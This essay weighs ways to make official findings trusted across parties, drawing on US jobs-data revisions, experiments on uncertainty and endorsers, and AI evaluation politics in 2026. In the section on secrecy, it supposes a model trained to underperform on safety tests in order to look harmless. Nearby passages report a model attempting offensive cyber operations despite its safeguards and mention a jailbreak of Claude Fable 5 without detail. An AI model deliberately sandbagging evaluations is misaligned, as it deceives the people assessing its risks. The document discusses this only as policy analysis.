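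The 2025 error may have been a one-off or a sign of a deeper problem. The Cleveland Fed's economists found it just outside the ±0.5% range that BLS has treated as normal, and their tests detected no lasting change in the pattern since 1965. They also found that past benchmark revisions help predict later ones, which should not happen if the errors were random. Decker generally praises the survey and points out that annual GDP revisions have been more than twice as large. But most of the 2025 error came from employers' answers or failure to answer, and only 14% came from the model for new and closing firms. The share of selected employers who take part fell from about 58% before 2020 to 43% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Outsiders could find these weaknesses because BLS publishes the information needed to look for them.

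### The same revisions as evidence of fraud

Politicians used the revisions too. In 2024 The Dispatch reported a post by Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, that began "Another fake jobs report out from Biden-Harris government today". Rubio complained that BLS had revised down 16 of the last 17 reports after the media had run flattering headlines. The Dispatch agreed that there had been large downward revisions, but quoted an analyst who attributed them to factors such as the timing of employers' replies.

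On 1 August 2025 President Trump called that day's jobs numbers "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", and he used the revisions to justify dismissing the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). He also accused the bureau of overstating job growth by about 818,000 before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris. BLS had published that figure itself, as a preliminary benchmark estimate, in August 2024, more than two months before the vote. By the time Trump cited it, BLS had replaced it with a final correction of nearly 600,000.

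The accusations contradict each other. When BLS lowered job estimates that had been too high under Biden, Republicans called the high first estimates the trick. The first estimates for May and June 2025 were also too high, which made Trump's record look better for two months, but he called the downward revision the trick. A few weeks before he said so, according to CEPR, a left-leaning research centre, an administration spokesperson had dismissed "baseless attempts to undermine confidence in BLS data".

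In September 2025 BLS published a preliminary benchmark revision that cut its estimate of job growth in the year to March by 911,000. PolitiFact reported that the White House presented the cut as proof of Biden's poor economic record and as a reason for firing the bureau's commissioner. An administration statement in the Washington Examiner's *Payroll job count to be revised down by 911,000, BLS says* accused the bureau's leaders of using outdated methods and questioned their "motivation". By February 2026 the left-wing outlet Truthout was using downward revisions against Trump in *January Jobs Report Gains Mask Year of Downward Job Revisions*, though as evidence of a weak economy and not of fraud.

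### Tests for partisan error

If BLS staff wanted to help Democrats, they could publish high first estimates under Democratic presidents and low ones under Republicans, then correct them with later data once the headlines had passed. Since BLS keeps every version of its figures public, anyone can look for that pattern.

Several people have checked Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) revisions for partisan bias. Economist Writing Every Day's *BLS Has Been Getting Better at Estimating Jobs* (2025) compares revisions by presidential term. From Clinton onwards, BLS later revised the figures up for Democratic presidents, so they got less credit at the time than they had earned. The Daily Economy's *Are the BLS and Other Government Statistical Agencies Partisan?* compares first estimates since 2000 with final ones. More than 90% were within 0.25% of the final figure. Five missed by more than 0.5%.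 Two of those came from economic shocks, and of the other three, one helped a Democratic president, one helped a Republican and one hurt a Republican.

That second test is weaker than it sounds. Three cases are too few to reveal a bias, because all three would favour a given party by chance one time in eight. And 0.25% of 160 million jobs is 400,000, far more than a typical monthly gain, so a politically useful bias could fall within that range. The near-zero average of the monthly revisions is better evidence, because a bias of 50,000 jobs a month would add up to 600,000 in a year, and BLS would find it when it checked its estimates against the tax records.

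Gaps of this size did appear in the benchmark revisions of 2024 and 2025, which covered mostly Biden's term, as a sceptic could point out. But the survey also overstated employment by an unusual amount in the year to March 2019, under Trump, and in the year to March 2009, mostly under George W. Bush. Decker's figures suggest that the state of the economy affects the size of revisions more than the party in office does, since the monthly revisions were largest in the recession of 2008–2009 and after the pandemic.

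All of these comparisons rely on the final figure being accurate. If BLS could fake that one too, comparing early and late versions would prove nothing. Faking it would be hard, though, because the tax records behind it come from state agencies, some under Republican governors and some under Democratic ones. The Market Monetarist's *Lies, Damned Lies, and… Actually Pretty Accurate Statistics* (2025) partly avoids this problem by predicting the official jobs figures from the usual relationships between different measures of employment, without using who is president. The official figures followed the predicted path under both Biden and Trump.

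The Daily Economy, a free-market outlet, adds a reason to expect this result even if officials act only in their own interest. It argues that bureaucrats want secure budgets, and that an agency that looks partisan will lose its budget when the other party takes office. This explains why staff would want to look neutral, but it is less convincing as a reason for them to avoid bias too small for anyone to notice.

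### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Few voters will run such tests, so a lot depends on how ordinary readers react when officials admit that a figure is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough early study of this question. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers.

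In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the figure, for example 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that the estimate "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the figure and how trustworthy its authors were. The vague wording lowered trust in the figure from 4.52 to 3.51. The range lowered it by 0.21, a difference that could have been due to chance, and did not change the authors' rating.

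Later experiments changed one thing at a time. Doubling or halving the width of the range made little difference, probably because readers didn't know what width was normal. Adding the word "estimated" did no harm, but readers didn't take it to mean that the figure was uncertain. In a real article on the BBC site, some readers saw unemployment reported as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty and trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Pooling the online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary) and a vague hedge lowered it by 0.55.

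Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the exercise with 10,519 people in 12 countries, including the United States, in the first months of Covid-19. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The researchers then showed 2,309 British adults figures for daily deaths, either for the past week or predicted for the next one. The predictions had a much wider range, as forecasts usually do, yet people trusted them about as much as the current figures.

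The table gives the change in average rating on the seven-point scale, compared with people who saw the bare figure. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from chance.

| Experiment | Trust in figure, with range | Trust in figure, with vague hedge | Trust in source, with range | Trust in source, with vague hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | −0.21* | −1.01 | +0.03* | −0.36 |
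| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.06* | −0.12 |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | +0.11* | −0.36 | no clear change | no clear change |

So an agency can state a range with little loss of trust. But Kerr and colleagues never found the increase in trust that the case for openness would lead one to hope for. They describe another team's Covid-19 study, in which people who saw predicted deaths as a range afterwards expressed less trust in scientists generally. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes earlier work on environmental risks in which ranges made the government look honest and competent to between 25% and 49% of participants, and dishonest and incompetent to between 8% and 20%. An average effect near zero can hide a rise in trust in one group and a fall in another. If those groups matched party lines, stating a range would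 widen the partisan gap without changing overall trust.

The fourth experiment by van der Bles and colleagues is the closest test of that danger. A national British sample read that 101,000 more people had come from the European Union than had left in 2017, and some participants also saw a range of 68,000 to 132,000. People hostile to immigration trusted the number and the civil servants less than people who favoured it. Showing the range neither widened nor narrowed that gap.

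### Does explaining revisions help?

Galvão and Mitchell (2022), in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, tested a case closer to the payroll dispute. The ONS funded the work and had some stake in the result. They showed more than 7,000 British adults, in 2018 and again in 2020, the latest official GDP figure. Some saw only the figure. Others also read that it was "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available", or saw a range or a bell curve showing how far it might move. The bell curve improved understanding most, making people 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to correctly judge the chance that growth would fall within a given band.

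None of this changed people's suspicions much. When asked why the ONS revises its figures, 26% of people in 2018 and 22% in 2020 chose vested interests as a reason. The explanations moved that share by less than five points, which could have been chance. In both years, about half or more correctly said that new information had come in. People who already knew what GDP was and trusted the ONS learned the most from the charts. The verbal explanations made estimates of the uncertainty worse among people who were uninformed and distrustful.

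These experiments leave out the hardest part of the American case, because participants read a calm text once and no politician told them that the revision proved a fraud. The researchers also did not test how people respond when an assessor discloses a stake in the result, such as a mandate to promote its own country's products. According to Lupia and McCubbins's account, such a disclosure should make listeners believe the speaker less, unless it comes with some check on the speaker, because they learn that the speaker's interests differ from theirs.

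### Ammunition for critics, or a way to settle the matter

The main complaint against openness is that it rewards the agencies that hide the most. The monthly unemployment rate, from a separate survey of about 60,000 households, never gets a benchmark revision because no fuller count of the unemployed exists to check it against. Decker warns that this is not a point in its favour, but it does mean that nobody can run a headline about hundreds of thousands of unemployed people vanishing from the count. The payroll figure has drawn accusations partly because BLS can check it and does so in public.

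News coverage makes this worse, since large corrections attract attention and small ones do not. When BLS announced the cut of 79,000 in August 2026, *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026), from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, noted how little attention it received. People who hear only about the big revisions will think they are typical. An agency could help correct that impression by publishing the normal range of revisions beside every first estimate, which would do little harm if the experiments on ranges are right. The same would apply to error margins in AI tests.

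Most people never see the margin of error on an official figure. In a March 2026 poll by the American survey firm SSRS (2026), 39% of adults said they had ever used or talked about federal statistics for school, work or anything else. A third neither agreed nor disagreed that the figures are generally accurate, and 44% had no view either way on whether the agencies' staff are honest and professional. Brookings reports that about 80% of people who have used federal statistics trust them, against about half of all adults. Using the statistics may build trust, but people who distrust them also have less reason to use them.

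Defenders of openness reply that voters do not need to read the methods if critics from both sides do. This partly happened in 2025. The Economic Policy Institute's *Today's BLS preliminary benchmark revisions are necessary for timely and accurate data*, from the left, and Reason, from the libertarian right, both explained that BLS revises its monthly estimates because some employers respond late. Reason added that outside analysts would quickly catch faked numbers because the totals would no longer match the many subgroup figures. It expected an administration that wanted to hide bad news to publish fewer reports or change their timing instead. Outsiders can check only what an agency releases, so openness needs the fixed release calendar that shielding provides.

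The reply also assumes that people who doubt the figure will hear a critic's verdict from someone they will listen to. In 2025 the President's supporters heard the charge of fraud from the leader of their own party. An explanation from a left-leaning institute was unlikely to persuade them, however good its arithmetic, and one from a libertarian magazine that had criticised the President was not much more likely to. Publishing the method made it possible for a Republican they trusted to check the figure and vouch for it, but did not oblige one to.

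## The case for backing from both parties and from several assessors

Supporters of cross-party backing want people whom each side already trusts to examine an assessment before it comes out and put their names to the result, ideally after several assessors have reached it separately. They argue that most voters will never look up a release calendar or a methods handbook, and so will judge a claim by who stands behind it. A finding that reaches Republicans only through Democrats, scientists and civil servants will fail to persuade many of them, however good the testing was. Democrats will be just as wary of one that reaches them only through a Republican administration.

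It is reasonable to judge a claim by who endorses it. A farmer in Iowa cannot tell whether a hacking benchmark is fair, but may know from long experience that a certain senator has the same priorities and employs people who can ask the right questions. That meets both of Lupia and McCubbins's conditions for persuasion. Relying on endorsers is also quick, because they already have reputations, while an agency may need decades to earn one.

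### Who counts as an expert

An American experiment suggests that endorsement by eminent scientists may not be enough on its own. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) showed about 1,500 adults a photograph and CV of an invented scientist whose doctorate and post were at leading universities. Participants also read an extract from his supposed book, which said either that climate change was a grave danger or that it was too early to tell. They then judged whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

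Their answers depended on their values, which the researchers had measured separately. When the scientist warned of danger, 88% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as an expert, compared with 23% of people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom. When he played down the danger, the pattern reversed. The same thing happened with nuclear waste and laws on carrying concealed guns.

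These groups overlap with the parties but do not match them exactly. The result also does not prove that people reason badly, since someone with good grounds for a belief may sensibly think less of an expert who denies it. But the scientist's CV was identical in both versions, so his standing rose or fell because of his conclusion. A panel of distinguished experts could likewise lose one side's trust as soon as it published a finding that side disliked.

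### The same number from three sources

Alt, Lassen and Marshall (2016), in *Credible Sources and Sophisticated Voters*, attributed the same unemployment forecasts to different sources. They surveyed about 5,700 working-age Danes by telephone in early 2013, when unemployment was 6.5%, a centre-left coalition governed and the centre-right Liberals led the opposition. Interviewers first asked people to guess the current unemployment rate. They then asked most of them to assume that the central bank, the government or the Liberals forecast "almost 7%" or "around 5%" for 2013, with the source and figure assigned at random. Finally, they asked people for their own forecast.

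A comparison group that heard no forecast expected 9.0% on average, which was far too high, so every version of the forecast lowered expectations. The table shows the drop in percentage points. Alt and colleagues counted people as well informed if their guess at the current rate was within 1.5 points of the truth.

| Source of the forecast | Everyone, "almost 7%" | Everyone, "around 5%" | Well informed, "around 5%" | Less informed, "around 5%" |
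|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | 1.12 | 1.66 | 0.91 | 2.39 |
| Government | 0.85 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 2.29 |
| Opposition Liberals | 0.92 | 1.34 | 0.78 | 2.19 |

The central bank was both the most persuasive messenger and the most trusted. In the comparison group, 67% trusted it, against 27% for the Liberals and 17% for the government. But the government was about three quarters as persuasive as the central bank with only a quarter as many people trusting it. A more trusted messenger therefore helped less than the trust figures alone would suggest.

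Well-informed Danes also took the parties' motives into account. They believed a low unemployment forecast, which makes the government look good, more when it came from the opposition than from the government, although the difference was close to what chance could produce. Less informed people made no distinction between the parties.

How people had voted made no difference. Supporters of the governing parties gave no extra weight to the government's forecast, and Liberal voters gave none to the Liberals'. This counts against the idea that each side needs its own endorser, but unemployment is an easy case because hardly anyone wants more of it and nobody had told these Danes that the forecast was a fraud. A count of the steps that a model completed in a cyber test may be similarly easy, but a statement that AI is dangerous enough to need strict laws probably is not.

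### Speaking against one's own side

Climate change is closer to that harder case, because American opinion on it splits by party. The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs described their experiment on it in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018). They had 1,338 people read an article in which a Republican politician disputed the scientific consensus. For some readers, the article also included a correction, credited to scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

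Republicans and independents changed their views most when the correction came from Republicans. The effect on whether they saw climate change as a serious problem was up to 15% larger than when scientists made the correction. Even Democrats agreed more with the science after a Republican correction than after a Democratic one. But only about 270 participants were Republicans, so there were fewer than 70 for each version.

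In their smaller pilot study, Democrats agreed slightly less that human activity causes climate change after reading a Republican correction. Republicans who read only the denial rated their agreement at 5.4 out of 10. A Republican correction raised this to 6.2, while corrections from scientists (5.6) and Democrats (5.5) hardly changed it. Democrats averaged 8.4 without a correction and 8.0 with a Republican one, a drop of borderline statistical significance. The partisan gap shrank from 2.9 points to 1.7, but about a third of that narrowing came from Democrats agreeing less. The wording of the corrections varied in the pilot, which may explain the drop among Democrats.

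Republican corrections probably work because they are surprising. The doubter from the earlier example put the chance of danger at 36% after the announcement. Suppose a senator from the doubter's own party, known for opposing AI regulation, would endorse a true finding 50% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. That senator's endorsement raises the doubter's estimate to 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.049), or about 73%. If a senator who favors regulation would endorse a true finding 90% of the time and a false one 70% of the time, that senator's endorsement raises the estimate only to about 41%.

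A politician's endorsement is convincing when it puts their career at risk, but few politicians will take that risk. Benegal and Scruggs mention Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who called for action on climate change and lost his party's primary in 2010. A law requiring members of both parties to sign an assessment would reliably produce signatures, but each would be less convincing because voters would know the signer had no choice.

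Military officials could also endorse assessments. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, gave 1,850 people an appeal about the dangers of climate change and credited it to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. The appeal could be more persuasive when credited to Republican leaders or military officials. Officers may be easier to recruit than politicians because they do not face primaries, and cyber attacks are close to their usual work.

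### The effect of one name

Party signals can already affect American opinion about AI. For *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults in June about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Some read that the proposal came from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator who sits with the Democrats, and others read about it without his name. Republican support was 59% without his name and 48% with it, while overall support was 69% without it and 64% with it.

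Verasight gives no margin of error for Republicans alone. If about 500 of them took part, split evenly, chance alone could produce a difference of about nine points, so the drop of 11 is probably real but could be much smaller than measured. The question was also about a policy, not a finding. Voters can reasonably guess from Sanders's name how such a fund would work, but they can learn little from it about whether a model broke into a simulated network.

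The same poll is more encouraging about cross-party assessment, with 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supporting independent third-party review of the most powerful models. Agreement in principle is easy to get, though, and the proposal about stock had majority support in both parties until a name was attached to it.

### When the evidence moves everyone

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) argues that evidence usually moves people in both parties even without endorsers, which suggests that endorsers are not essential. Coppock drew on a series of randomised experiments in which people read an argument or saw some facts and then gave their views. Republicans and Democrats repeatedly moved in the same direction by similar amounts. The shifts were small, around five percentage points, and between a third and a half of the effect remained after ten days. He found no case in which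 information pushed a group the opposite way.

In one experiment, people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, a single tax rate for everybody above a threshold. On a seven-point scale, support rose by 1.13 among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats in an online sample. Among people working in policy, it rose by 0.52 and 0.29 respectively. Coppock treats these as similar responses because both parties moved towards Paul's position. But the online Republicans moved about twice as far as the online Democrats, which widened the gap in support between the parties from an initial difference of more than a point. The article identified Paul as a Republican, which may have caused some of the difference.

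When opinion in both parties moves by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. If 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans accept a finding, and a clear explanation adds five points to each, the gap is still 30 points. *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) records a discussion of this problem among five political scientists. Diana Mutz asked how consensus could come from such parallel movement. Andrew Little replied that theory predicts convergence mainly for beliefs about facts, which is encouraging for AI testing. Eunji Kim and John Sides doubted that voters often encounter arguments without party labels.

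Coppock deliberately sets such labels aside. He accepts that news of a party's position can push its supporters one way and its opponents the other, and he suspects that these signals, along with the different information each side sees, explain much of the existing gap between the two groups. His results therefore do not refute the case for endorsers, but they suggest a different role for them. People can be persuaded somewhat by evidence alone, provided that both sides hear it and their own leaders do not tell them to reject it, and endorsers can help meet those conditions.

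A hostile leader's claims do not always outweigh the facts. Porter, Wood and Bahador (2019), in *Can presidential misinformation on climate change be corrected?*, showed people false statements by President Trump about climate change and then, in some cases, a correction. The correction moved Republicans less than Democrats, but Trump's claims never affected Republicans' factual beliefs more than the facts did. The correction did not change anyone's policy preferences. *Updating amidst Disagreement*, an experiment on party signals, found that partisans who know their own party's view also take account of the other side's when they can answer on a scale. A joint statement by the two parties gives partisans both views at once.

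### Bodies that serve both parties

Congress has two long-established offices that serve both parties. It created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, partly to avoid relying on the President's budget office for figures. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director for four years, on the advice of both budget committees. CBO estimates what bills would cost and does not recommend policies.

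The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term, longer than any president can serve. The President nominates the Comptroller General after a commission of congressional leaders from both parties suggests names, and cannot legally fire them afterwards. GAO takes requests from a committee's senior minority member as well as its chair, and prints the audited agency's objections alongside its own findings.

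Neither office was set up to test AI systems, but Congress could copy their design. An assessor that depends on both parties for its budget and its requests has a reason not to favor either one. But voters may not notice. In March 2017, CBO estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. The Trump administration attacked the estimate, even though CBO's director, Keith Hall, had worked in George W. Bush's White House and been appointed under a Republican Congress. Hall's background gave Republicans a reason to believe him, but few people outside Washington would have known about it.

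A balanced expert panel is a looser arrangement, in which sceptics and pessimists about AI would sit together and publish what they could agree on. Research on expert disagreement gives some idea of how much that would be. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast. On whether AI threatens human survival, 82% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions compared contradicted each other. The two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, and seldom about current facts.

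For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what the technology can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. They could probably sign the same account of a capability evaluation, but they seem unlikely to sign the same forecast. Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and people may concede more in private than in an interview. But Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months produced little agreement.

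If the panel disagreed, it could still publish both forecasts and explain which assumptions separate them. Readers would see that some disagreements are honest, although politicians could cite whichever forecast suited them. Having equal numbers of experts on each side would also mislead the public on any question where nearly all experts agree.

### The International AI Safety Report

The largest panel of this kind spans countries, not parties. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other experts reviewed the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Governments requested the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The panel gave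 technical comments, and the writers had full control of the content.

The 29 included China, India, Britain, France and Saudi Arabia. The chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back this one. Governments that agree on little else support the report, which should impress a reader who worries about national bias. But an American who takes cues from the administration doesn't have its endorsement to go on, and may well count China's support against the report.

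The report also depends on one government more than its list of backers suggests. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) states that Britain commissioned it and that its secretariat sits inside UK AISI. That arrangement may involve only office space and staff, but because of it a sceptic will not count the report and UK AISI as two separate assessors when they agree.

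The value of having several assessors depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two assessors has a 20% chance of wrongly calling a harmless system dangerous. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same system only 4% of the time. If they use the same flawed test, both will be wrong up to 20% of the time, and the second opinion adds almost nothing. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 was a single assessment, so the second government's backing added more reassurance about motives than about accuracy.

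### Outside evaluators and their critics

Third-party evaluators, organisations outside both government and the AI companies, could offer assessments independent of any administration. METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do, is among the best known. Its position shows how hard it is to find an assessor that no one distrusts.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, September 2026) reports that critics have attacked METR and similar groups for their ties to effective altruism and to the companies they examine. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members see advanced AI as a grave danger. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former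 official who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

METR replied that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have built such systems are well placed to test them. This second argument is a fair defence of METR's competence, but it does not address the complaint about its interests, because critics object to the same closeness to the industry that gives evaluators their skill.

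The two charges seem to conflict, since a believer in AI doom would exaggerate the danger and a friend of the companies would play it down. Some critics reconcile them by arguing that companies gain from alarm, because strict rules keep out smaller competitors. In the Verasight poll, 43% of Americans similarly thought that AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly for the companies' benefit, and only 9% thought they were genuine attempts to protect the public.

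Other candidates also have problems. Curi reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its military ties might reassure some conservatives, but a firm that sells evaluations wants to keep its customers. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models, which would mean relying on competitors to assess each other. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack, who might have admirers in both parties, but one person cannot test every new model. The White House prefers that the industry find ways to police itself.

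Outside evaluators also need the companies' permission to test their models. A company decides which models to hand over, for how long and with how much information, and it can decline to renew the arrangement with an evaluator it dislikes. An evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has a motive to soften its findings, and the public cannot tell whether a mild report reflects a safe system or a cautious evaluator.

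Redacting passages before publication causes a similar difficulty. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. The next month METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up. This reason is plausible, but a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same one.

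METR's willingness to contradict its host counts in its favour. It also wrote that Anthropic's own risk report had understated the speed-up. An evaluator that depends on a company for access takes a risk by criticising it, as a Republican does by correcting another Republican. But readers have to accept METR's judgement of the missing pages, so the arrangement works best for people who already trusted METR.

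### A clearinghouse to choose the auditors

Some of these problems arise because the company picks its own examiner. In the Federation of American Scientists memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms and accredit those that meet minimum standards. The clearinghouse would choose the auditor for each AI company that opted in, and those companies would pay fees to finance the audits.

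The memo compares this with financial auditing, in which outside accountants check companies' books and an independent board oversees the accountants. It also criticises AI safety claims for resting entirely on tests by AI companies or vendors they select. This overstates the problem, since the American and British governments' testing centres also run tests.

Neutral assignment would let an auditor write a harsh report without fear of losing a client. It would also answer part of the complaint about METR, since no company could be accused of choosing a friendly examiner. Pooled fees could help new auditors get started, including some whom conservatives find easier to trust. With more auditors, two with different backgrounds could assess the same model.

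The opt-in fee is the main weakness for public confidence, because a company with something to hide can stay out. The public might then learn most about the companies that least need watching. Choosing the auditor also does not settle what the auditor may see or publish. The clearinghouse would have to write rules on access and redaction into the terms of accreditation, but few companies would join a voluntary scheme that demanded too much.

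It is harder to settle who should control the clearinghouse. The memo warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and that partisan influence on them is growing. Its proposal would still let a federal body decide who counts as a qualified auditor. An administration that disliked METR could refuse to accredit it, and the next administration could refuse a firm with Republican ties.

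Congress could give the clearinghouse a board with equal numbers from each party, as it did with the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. No more than three of that commission's six members may belong to one party, and it needs four votes to act. Neither party can use the commission against the other, but it has often deadlocked. AI companies release new models every few weeks, so if the board spent a month arguing over which auditor to send, the model could already be on sale.

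## The case for withholding findings and keeping assessors close to the President

A president, unlike a board split between the parties, can act on a warning the same day. People who want to keep AI assessments inside the executive branch value that speed. They want national security officials to get frank advice and act on it, and they accept some public doubt in exchange.

### Reasons for secrecy and presidential control

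Both attackers and defenders can use a capability report. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations in their tests. Companies needed that warning, but a criminal could have used it to choose the model, since Moonshot was about to let anyone download it. A report on an unreleased model could do more harm by exposing a weak safeguard before the developer has fixed it, or by showing a rival state how far behind it is and which abilities to copy. If officials also published the tests, a foreign developer could train a model to fail them on purpose and appear harmless.

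The strength of the security argument for withholding findings depends on what officials withhold and for how long. Publishing that Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps does not teach anyone how to complete them, and anyone can test an open-weight model once it is released. Officials have a much better reason to withhold an unfixed flaw in a model that millions of people already use. The argument is strongest for test methods, unreleased models and unfixed flaws, and it weakens once a flaw is fixed.

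The government may also need to keep findings secret to get access to companies' AI systems. Testing is voluntary, and a company that expects a damaging headline can stop taking part. Confidential testing may give the government better information than public testing would, even though the public gets less.

There is also a democratic argument for elected control, since voters can remove a president but not a scientist at NIST. If a tester's report could take a product away from millions of customers, someone voters can punish should make that decision. An independent assessor may also be useless if nobody in power listens. ABC News reported the view that moving AI testers closer to President Trump could give them more prominence and perhaps more money.

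The accountability argument works only if voters learn enough to judge the decision. When officials withhold both the finding and their reasons, voters see what the government did but cannot tell whether it was sensible. Members of Congress can read classified findings on the public's behalf, as the intelligence committees do with spying, but then the public has to trust those members.

### The June order and the instruction to stop publishing

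President Trump wrote part of this view into Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

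The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmarks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defences and keep the United States ahead in AI. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepted that few people would object to its separate aims, such as hardening federal systems and prosecuting criminals who use AI. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard and apply it, and that it contains no public definition of a covered frontier model. An outsider who heard that a model had fallen below the threshold would therefore not know what the threshold was.

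On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing and sharing results inside the government.

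Security may not have been the only motive. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group, and Gizmodo described a fight inside the administration over who reviews the most powerful models. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. The public knew of the instruction only through unnamed sources, so it could not check the wording, the reasons or when the pause would end.

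An objection soon came from the President's own party. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), he accepted the NSA's role and the danger that adversaries would steal American technology, but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones. Because Budd's case rested on competition with China, a supporter of the President could agree with it without thinking that anyone had acted in bad faith.

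### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the day of the Journal's report, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. The company had repeatedly said models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without such safeguards.

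Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, then found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. In *The week that changed AI*, written with Sebastian Herrera for Fortune, Nolan (2026) reconstructed what followed from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that the cyber abilities of every leading company's models worried him.

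On Friday the administration told Anthropic to repair the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then imposed export controls. His directive, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export even when nothing crosses a border. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. This appears to have been the first time the US government forced a commercial AI product offline (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

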